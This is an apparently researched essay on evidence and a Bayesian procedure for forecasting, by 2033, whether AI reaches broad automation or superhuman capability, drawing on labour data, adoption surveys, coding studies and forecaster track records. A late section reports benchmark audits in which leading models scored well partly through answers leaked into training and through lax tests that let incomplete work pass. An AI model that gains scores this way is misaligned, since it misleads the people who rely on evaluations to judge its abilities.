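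After adopting AI, an employer has to connect it to the firm's files and software and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Large savings usually require reorganising jobs as well. If the firm's service becomes cheaper, customers may buy more of it, which creates work. People also keep the tasks that AI can't do.

Flat employment doesn't refute the broad automation claim. Suppose AI could do the work that takes up 60% of the hours in an occupation. If half of employers adopt it and give it a third of the work it could do, AI takes over 10% of the hours. If lower prices then raise demand by 6%, the occupation still needs 0.9 × 1.06, or about 95%, of its former hours. Employers could make that 5% cut just by not replacing some of the people who leave.

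Recent surveys suggest that many firms are still in the early stages of adoption. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, 84% said AI had not changed their workforce, while 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added staff.

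Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American firms, all Anthropic customers. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says only two firms had abolished a job and dismissed someone because of automation, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut back on contractors, whose tasks are often easy to specify and hand over. Integration often stalled because it needed help from experts, who were reluctant to build their own replacements. The firms that benefited most had reorganised work, for example by having programmers help design products and talk to clients. A sample of 58 customers can't give rates for the whole economy, but it shows how AI could reduce employment without many dismissals.

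### Adoption surveys and laboratory revenue

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and bookkeeping. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Treating the two sets of answers as one series would make the change of wording look like a surge in adoption.

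With the new wording, the share for all US businesses rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For the largest firms, it reached about 41%. The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October, this time to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements should still answer yes, so a rise in this series would not support a claim of superhuman capability.

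The share of firms that use AI also doesn't show how much work AI does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

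Revenue at least shows how much customers are willing to pay. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic had passed that annualised figure by the end of July. Axios cited unnamed sources for OpenAI's figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). The two figures total about $135 billion a year, little more than 1% of what American workers earn. But if AI did work for a tenth of the human price, that revenue could pay for work that would cost $1.35 trillion if people did it. The revenue could also come entirely from tools that help people work faster. Revenue alone doesn't show which is happening, so it is weak evidence for the broad automation claim and weaker still for the superhuman claim.

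### Young workers and missing vacancies

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment at 25,000 US firms through payroll records. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over the whole period, their employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18% relative to the least exposed. For workers of all ages, the difference was much smaller, with employment growing by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

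Young people's employment did worse in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to AI. It had no clear relationship with how often people use AI as a collaborator. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff, but other studies that the lab reviews point to different causes. Danish researchers found the same difference between age groups, but changes within firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged the use of AI. Another team found that the jobs' suitability for remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring.

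Vacancies show a wider decline. The credit insurer Coface and a French research group compared job advertisements in France with their level before ChatGPT. According to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026), each additional ten percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies by the third quarter of 2026, compared with other occupations in the same sector. The shortfall was similar for jobs requiring more than four years' experience and those requiring less than one. This is compatible with the American figures if employers are hiring less but seldom dismissing anyone, because experienced workers can stay in their jobs, while young people need to find one. Coface's researchers say their data can't isolate the effect of AI.

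AI has not produced mass unemployment. Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, puts the US rate at 4.1%, half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out. He contrasts it with a 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could push unemployment as high as 20% within five years. That deadline is still years away, and whether unemployment rises that far depends on employers as well as on AI.

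Large job losses would be much better evidence for broad automation than for superhuman capability. If unemployment reached 15% in 2031 because AI had replaced clerks, call-centre staff and junior programmers, we would know that AI did their work well enough and cheaply enough, but not how it compared with the best lawyers or scientists. A forecaster would also have to rule out other causes. The number of self-employed people in the Netherlands fell by 62,000 in a year, for example, but Welingelichte Kringen attributes this mainly to stricter checks on employers who disguise employees as contractors.

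### More code, but not much more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gains on individual tasks carries through to finished products. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

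| Stage of work | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output is

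*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The part that AI doesn't improve limits the gain, as in the speed-up formula for AI research.

They also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in three of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

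The study could miss real gains because it leaves out software that companies write for their own use and judges quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Counting releases also misses improvements within each release. But *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which used a different method, found a similar contrast. AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and this had raised programmers' output of code by 3.6%.

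If releases grew almost as fast as commits, that would be better evidence for the broad automation claim than another jump in lines of code, because AI would probably have taken over much of the reviewing. App use is less informative because people have limited time for apps, so it could stay flat even if AI did everything.

### Freelance demand

Freelance markets should react to AI sooner than payrolls do, because clients can stop ordering work at any time. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a study of this market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports shifting demand, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same line of work, but the hourly rates clients offered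 were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours on AI-related projects in the first 90 days. These projects were evidently bigger but paid little more per hour.

OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from a reassuring result. OpenAI sells the technology that many freelancers fear and presents Upwork as one of its customers. Clients can also look for Upwork freelancers inside ChatGPT (The AI Economy, *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*, 2026). The figures may well be right, but budgets for AI-related projects don't reflect the jobs that clients no longer post.

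Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Education, work history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and price became a better one.

The platforms' own results also show a decline. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) reports that the value of transactions on Upwork fell by about 4% in the second quarter of 2026, to $966 million. Fiverr lost more than a quarter of its buyers in the year to September, though the remaining buyers spent 12.9% more each. Together, these two changes imply that total spending on Fiverr fell by about 18%.

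These declines of 4% and 7% are unsurprising given what AI could do at the time. The Upwork figures end in the spring, when the best AI completed at most 15.8% of freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, the record as of July. Even if clients had used AI for every project it could complete, demand would probably have fallen by less than a sixth. The reported record of 41.3% dates from November, after the Upwork figures end.

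The agreement may be a coincidence, because demand began to fall long before AI could complete whole projects. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job postings up to July 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, postings for work that was easy to automate fell by 21% compared with postings for manual-intensive work. A shop owner who writes product descriptions with a chatbot's help no longer needs a copywriter, even though AI didn't do the job unaided. Falling freelance demand can therefore result from AI assistance, so the decline doesn't support the broad automation claim.

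A better comparison will be possible in 2027. Welingelichte Kringen lists sound, images, reports and data gathering as the work AI does best on the index, and 3D models and building plans among the hardest. If the November score reflects what clients want, spending on the first group should fall much faster than spending on the second. If spending on both holds up equally well, clients may be slow to switch, or they may care about something the evaluators didn't measure.

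### Whether diffusion limits the speed of change

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress, a view he set out with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*. In an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want AI to learn on them, especially where mistakes could have serious consequences. He expects the economy to change gradually, over decades.

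Cotra replies that AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of the economy. They could use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, and sell only enough products to stay in business. Practice on games, code and internal work might transfer to other fields, so that an AI would need, for example, 10,000 samples of real legal work instead of ten million. She agrees that replacing every last job would take a long time, because the most cautious professions would hold it back. But she is concerned with where the first drastic effects appear, and she notes that regulation won't slow down harmful uses as it does helpful ones.

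Narayanan's argument combines two kinds of delay. Hospitals may take ten years to buy AI that can already do a task, which delays the statistics but doesn't affect either claim. AI may also be unable to learn a task until hospitals use it, in which case slow adoption delays the capability itself and makes both claims less likely to come true by 2033. Cotra's reply mainly addresses this second delay, and it succeeds only if skills learned inside AI companies transfer well to outside work.

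Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if records from AI companies showed staff deferring to AI across very broad areas, with AI leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. METR's assessment of Anthropic provides part of that evidence. It supports Cotra's view of how quickly AI companies can put AI to work on their own research, but it mostly covers coding and experiments. It doesn't show that AI could run a procurement department, let alone one in a company that had never used AI.

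### Figures that could separate the two claims

Broad automation might produce very fast economic growth without superhuman AI, so such growth may not be a reliable sign of it. Suppose AI took over half of all work during seven years, and the people it freed moved to the other half and were equally productive there. Output would double, which adds about 10% a year, even if no AI outperformed an expert.

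The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of what it calls transformation, meaning explosive growth driven by AI. In this scenario, machines replace labour so well that building more of them is enough to drive growth. As of May 2026, seven of the indicators showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is the rising share of income going to owners of capital instead of workers, but that share was rising long before ChatGPT. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain, showed no break from recent years.

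Productivity growth is the more useful indicator for telling the claims apart. Replacing staff with cheaper machines can raise growth for a while, but the effect fades once firms have made the switch. If growth stayed at several times its past rate after that, the most likely reason would be inventions arriving faster than human researchers had been able to produce them. Even then, a few productive fields could account for the growth, which would not be enough to establish the superhuman claim.

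Firms' decisions about human review are more specific evidence. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and prevents $60 worth of mistakes in that time, a firm saves money by removing her, even though she still improves the work. Her removal would support the claim of broad automation. If firms paid extra for work that no expert had touched, because the experts' changes made it worse, AI would have surpassed those experts, as Stockfish has surpassed grandmasters. This would support the claim of superhuman capability only if the experts were among the best in their fields and the same thing happened in nearly every field.

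At present, AI also creates some paid work for people. According to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 14% of small businesses get paid to fix AI's output, and 23% have gained customers who specifically want a person to do the work. Customers' preference for people, along with laws that require a professional's signature, could keep people reviewing AI's work long after their review has stopped improving the results.

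## Weighing the evidence from 2027 to 2033

Hundreds of new results about AI will appear between now and the end of 2033, and some will conflict. A forecaster who reacts to each one as it appears will probably give too much weight to the dramatic ones and overlook what doesn't happen. It is safer to decide in advance what each result would mean and then update by a fixed rule.

### The procedure

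1. Define outcomes that cannot occur together. For 31 December 2033, these are that neither claim has come true, that only the broad automation claim has, and that the superhuman claim has, with or without broad automation.
2. Give each outcome a starting probability, so that the three add up to 100%.
3. Choose observations that could tell the outcomes apart, each with a date and resolution criteria.
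4. Before any results are known, write down how probable each observation is under each outcome.
5. At the end of every year, take the observations that have come due. Multiply each outcome's probability by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then divide by the total so that the three add up to 100% again.

The third outcome merges two of the four combinations described at the start, because few observations would reveal superhuman AI that could not do most ordinary work. A reader who mainly cares about jobs would need to keep those two combinations separate.

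People are most likely to skip the fourth step. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which introduces a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's research ability imply. If two people read the same score differently and neither wrote down what they expected, the score can't show which of them was wrong. Once people know a result, they can also easily believe that their favoured view predicted it.

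A forecaster's starting probabilities should reflect the evidence available at the time. Someone who sets them in December 2026 has already taken the proof of the Riemann hypothesis into account and shouldn't update on it again in January.

### What earlier forecasts got wrong

Past forecasts are the best guide to how far to trust current ones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including experts in various fields and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, so they weren't simply sceptical about technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get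 right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

The institute's current expert panel has also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%, the forecast for 2030, when the survey results came out. A reader commented that this meant solving five problems, which implies a set of only 15, so the score is imprecise.

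In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. The panel evidently expected a longer wait, though an early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

A group with much shorter timelines predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030.

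| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
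| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Within this group, people who expected such machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted next year's benchmarks about equally well. A good record on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about 2033.

The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of progress, the opposite of the panels' mistake. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, found that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group prefers to average by category. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's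 32 months would take about 49, which puts superintelligence in mid-2029. The group also expected growth in training computation and research staff to slow, which moved its estimate to mid-2030. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but AI's effect on research speed was behind it.

Forecasts only a year ahead often fail too. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025.

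Nobody yet has a track record on the claims that matter most for 2033, because those claims take the longest to resolve. *Situational Awareness*, a forum post that grades a well-known 2024 essay of the same name after two years, marked some predictions wrong but had to leave "AGI by 2027" open.

### Setting the starting probabilities

One way to use these records is to adjust a slow forecast and a fast one for their past errors, then combine them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives about a 40% chance by 2050 of AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A slow forecast of 10% for superhuman capability by 2033 probably already corrects for the panel having been too cautious. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that dominates top experts before 2028. A fast forecast of 50% by 2033 allows for them having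 been too hasty and for superhuman capability being a harder standard to meet.

| | Neither | Broad automation only | Superhuman capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower view, 75% weight | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Faster view, 25% weight | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Combined | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The figures are illustrative, and the weights are a judgement that the evidence does not settle. With equal weights, the combined probabilities would be 25%, 45% and 30%. Recording both views and updating each separately is therefore useful, because it shows whether a conclusion depends on the starting point.

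Forecasters should also make their ranges wider than any single expert's. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If those are shares of the variance, the total spread is about 1.4 (√2) times one expert's, so one expert's ten-year range should become about 14 years.

### Why most headlines cannot separate the two claims

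A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one outcome than under another. Multiplying the odds between the two outcomes by this ratio gives the updated odds. If "broad automation only" has a probability of 45% and "neither" has 35%, the odds are about 1.3 to 1. An observation that is seven times as probable under "broad automation only" as under "neither" raises them to 9 to 1.

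Most headline results are about whether AI can match a professional at some kind of work. An AI that surpassed the best humans would pass nearly any such test, but so would one that worked only as well as a decent employee. Passing is therefore strong evidence against "neither", but it does little to distinguish between the other two outcomes.

A test can separate task automation from superhuman capability only if an AI of ordinary professional ability would usually fail it. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because AI could prove a famous and extremely hard theorem without ever surpassing the best historians or diplomats. More useful tests compare AI with the best people at work where AI has been weak.

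### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. The first observation is that the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, as scored by human judges, exceeds 90% by the end of 2028. The probability of this observation under the "neither" hypothesis is low but not zero, because AI could complete nearly all of the sampled freelance projects and still fail at most other work.

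| | Neither | Broad automation only | Superhuman capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Probability of a rate above 90% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| The two multiplied | 0.035 | 0.315 | 0.190 |
| Divided by the total, 0.54 | 6% | 58% | 35% |

The probability of superhuman capability rises from 20% to 35%, almost entirely because "neither" has become less probable. The ratio of its probability to that of "broad automation only" rises by a factor of just 0.95/0.70, or 1.36.

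The second observation is that in blind comparisons across several fields, experts prefer research agendas written by AI to those written by leading scientists. Suppose that, given an automation rate already above 90%, this result has a probability of 0.02 under "neither", 0.10 under broad automation only and 0.70 under superhuman capability.

| | Neither | Broad automation only | Superhuman capability |
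|---|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer the AI's agendas | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| They do not | 9% | 76% | 15% |

This result is seven times as likely under superhuman capability as under broad automation, so it can change which of the two is more probable. If both results are positive, the probability of superhuman capability rises from 10% to 67% on the slower view and from 50% to 91% on the faster view, which narrows the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 24.

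The forecaster should also work out what happens if the first observation fails to occur. The probabilities of that failure under the three outcomes are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05, so the outcomes move to 68%, 29% and 2%. Few people would want to cut superhuman capability from 20% to 2% because a freelance benchmark stood at 85% at the end of 2028, with five years still to go. Anyone who rejects that cut has set the 0.95 probability of the observation given superhuman capability too high. Lowering it to 0.80 makes little difference after a success, when superhuman capability rises to 31% instead of 35%, but after a failure superhuman capability falls to 8% instead of 2%.

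As another check, the updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to the starting probability. A forecaster who expects every possible result to raise the probability has therefore made a mistake. Here, the average is 0.54 × 35.2% + 0.46 × 2.2%, or 20%.

### Choosing informative questions

Hardly anyone has time to follow every possible observation, so the Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to choose between them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with a forecast, branches according to whether some earlier event happens, and shows the revised forecast at the end of each branch.

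The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each interviewee for events that were at least 10% likely and would change their forecast a lot, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements to narrow the list, then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question.

They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low, as does a likely event that would change nobody's mind. The measure uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, it is

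*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

*H* is 1 when *p* is 50% and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. An observation's rating is the average percentage by which learning its result would reduce *H*. In the worked example, the probability of superhuman capability starts at 20%, so *H* is 0.72. Learning whether the automation rate passes 90% would move that probability to either 35% or 2%, with an average *H* of 0.57, so the observation resolves about 20% of the uncertainty. The table gives this percentage for each observation on its own, using the likelihoods above.

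| Observation | Uncertainty resolved about "neither" | Uncertainty resolved about superhuman capability |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate above 90% by 2028 | 36% | 20% |
| Experts prefer AI's research agendas | 10% | 35% |

Even the 20% is inflated by the doubtful 0.95. With 0.80 instead, it falls to 9%.

Real forecasters expect to learn far less. The best question in McCaslin and colleagues' study, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, resolved 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best of the popular questions from forecasting websites resolved 0.28%. One reason is that those forecasts look ahead to 2100, much further than 2033, but the contrast is still a reason to doubt likelihoods that imply one result will settle the matter.

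Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That comparison is based on eight people, and one person's strong opinion could move a question to the top of the ranking. It also measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they do once they learn the answer. The researchers propose checking this when the questions start to resolve in 2030.

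The full process took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. For the two claims here, a forecaster could interview five people who expect superhuman AI by 2033 and five who don't, and ask each for an event by 2028 that would change their mind. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* explains that the political scientists Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock had earlier proposed using clusters of questions to show which of several imagined futures is emerging.

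Public forecasts may also supply some of the probabilities. On Metaculus, people can forecast in conditional pairs, giving the probability of an event if a condition is met and again if it is not. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* uses the example of a decline at Google's parent company, Alphabet, depending on whether Microsoft's search engine Bing gains market share. A pair like this can give the probability of superhuman capability given a high automation rate, whereas the likelihood is the probability of the high rate given superhuman capability. Bayes' rule converts one to the other. If superhuman capability has a probability of 20% overall and 35.2% given a high automation rate, and the high rate has a probability of 54%, then the likelihood of the high rate under superhuman capability is 0.352 × 0.54 / 0.20, or 0.95.

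### Results that come in groups

Suppose AI scores above 90% on ten benchmarks of ordinary professional work in the same year, and a forecaster applies the likelihoods 0.10, 0.70 and 0.95 to each result. The probability of superhuman capability rises to 90%, although no AI has been compared with the best people in any field. This happens because the calculation treats the ten results as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios, so a small ratio of 1.36 (0.95/0.70) for each result becomes about 21 for all ten.

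But if one general improvement in AI raised all ten scores, the last nine add little evidence to the first. Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall with those on the other three benchmarks in the 2025 survey, perhaps because all five depend on the same underlying capability.

The forecaster should therefore estimate the probability of each later result given the results already counted. Once the first benchmark has passed 90%, the probabilities that the next one does so might be 0.80, 0.95 and 0.97 under the three outcomes. If it does, the probabilities of those outcomes would change only slightly, from 6%, 58% and 35% to 5%, 59% and 36%.

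McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking superforecasters about every combination of answers to their four best questions. Four yes-or-no questions have a manageable 16 combinations, but ten would have 1,024. A forecaster with a long list should therefore group related observations and count only the most informative result from each group. Benchmarks of desk work could form one group, mathematics and coding another, and comparisons of judgement a third. A company's press release and ten news stories about it count as one result.

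### What to look for, and when

The table includes several tests proposed earlier that somebody would still have to run.

| By the end of | Observation | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Automation rate above 70%, with human judges | Moderate evidence against "neither" | Slight evidence for "neither"; the jump in late 2026 may have depended on one model |
| 2027 | METR's researchers adopt an evaluation that AI designed without help | Slight evidence for superhuman capability over broad automation only | Almost none, since judgement may lag by more than a year |
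| 2028 | Automation rate above 90% | Strong evidence against "neither" | Strong evidence for "neither", but weaker if all the failures are of one or two kinds, such as 3D models |
| 2028 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Moderate evidence against "neither" | Moderate evidence against superhuman capability, since automated AI research needs reliable coding |
| 2028 | AI beats human teams on more than half of the secret judgement tasks | Strong evidence for superhuman capability over broad automation only | Moderate evidence for broad automation only, if automation rates are high |
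| 2030 | Experts prefer AI's research agendas to leading scientists' | Strong evidence for superhuman capability | Moderate evidence for broad automation only, if automation rates are high |
| 2030 | AI passes more than half of the 400 desk tasks in a trial run | Very strong evidence against "neither" | Strong evidence for "neither", unless high prices caused the failures |
| 2033 | Three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | Slight evidence against "neither"; investors may be betting on future AI | Almost none |
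| 2033 | AI wins at least nine of ten fields in a spring rehearsal of the contest with leading experts | Very strong evidence for superhuman capability | Strong evidence against it, with only months left |

Two of the rows have published forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. For the three tiny companies, the median expert gives a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Neither forecast gives separate probabilities under each outcome, so the forecaster still has to estimate them.

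The same absence is stronger evidence as the deadline approaches. If AI has not beaten leading scientists at anything but mathematics by 2028, it has five years left to do so, compared with one year if it still hasn't by 2032. Each row therefore needs likelihoods specific to its date, and a row that fails in one year can return in a later year with new likelihoods.

If a government or company deliberately slows AI development, a result could be missing for reasons that have little to do with technical difficulty. The forecaster should still count its absence towards "neither", because a slowdown also makes both claims less likely to come true by the deadline.

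Something important will happen that isn't on the list. When it does, the forecaster should write down how likely an event at least that surprising was under each of the three outcomes, preferably before reading other people's opinions of it. Using the probability of the exact event exaggerates its importance, because any particular surprise is improbable under all three.

### When a test wears out

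A forecasting question tied to one benchmark may outlast the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three engineers had checked each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers quickly made it a standard measure of coding ability.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The leading models had also seen some of the answers in training.

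The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were nearly impossible to solve honestly. A perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers might therefore have scored about 84%. *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the surveyed forecasters had predicted 88% by the end of that year, so the benchmark's faults may explain part of their error. Epoch AI doubted this, citing separate analyses that put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10%.

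OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

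If 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% means the best model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the tests were so lax that incomplete work could pass. A forecasting question on whether AI would exceed 80% on SWE-bench Pro by the end of 2026 would have resolved "yes", but that result would have been little evidence of programming ability.

Both audits came from OpenAI, which sells models and competes on these scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that leaked answers can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, which would give OpenAI a reason to retire the benchmark. The faults OpenAI documented are real, but a developer shouldn't decide when a forecasting question needs a new test.

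Questions can also fail in other ways. One in the 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April of that year, so the question had no answer. Tests based on live work, such as fixing open software faults, can lose their meaning as AI takes over the easy cases. Second Thoughts suggests counting the share of *closed* faults that AI fixed without help. This avoids the problem, but it measures the AI tools people already use, so it can't assess a new model.

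A question meant to last seven years should therefore state its threshold in terms of human work wherever possible. "At least as good as the paid professional's on 90% of projects" still makes sense if the Remote Labor Index disappears, whereas "90% on the Remote Labor Index" doesn't. It also needs a replacement clause such as this one:

- The test counts as worn out if its publisher withdraws it, if nobody runs it on a leading AI system for 12 months, or if an independent audit finds that more than 10% of its tasks have faulty grading or leaked answers.
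- A committee of three people, named in 2027, then has 90 days to choose a replacement. No member may work for a company that develops AI models or own shares in one.
- The new test must sample the same kind of work and compare AI with the same group of people. Before accepting it, the committee has outside experts check 100 tasks chosen at random, and it rejects the test if more than ten are faulty.
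- A threshold stated in terms of human work stays the same. If the threshold is only a score, at least five AI systems take both tests, without the tasks known to be faulty, and the committee uses their results to convert it.
- The committee publishes the new threshold before anyone runs the latest systems on the new test. Forecasters write down new likelihoods at the same time.
- A question that has already resolved stays resolved, unless the audit shows that faulty tasks or leaked answers decided the result.
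- If the committee finds no suitable test within a year, it decides by majority, from published evidence, whether AI would have met the original threshold on a sound version of the old test.

With this clause, a question about SWE-bench Verified would have remained valid after February 2026, but it would not have switched to SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, a check of 100 random tasks would almost certainly have found more than ten broken ones.
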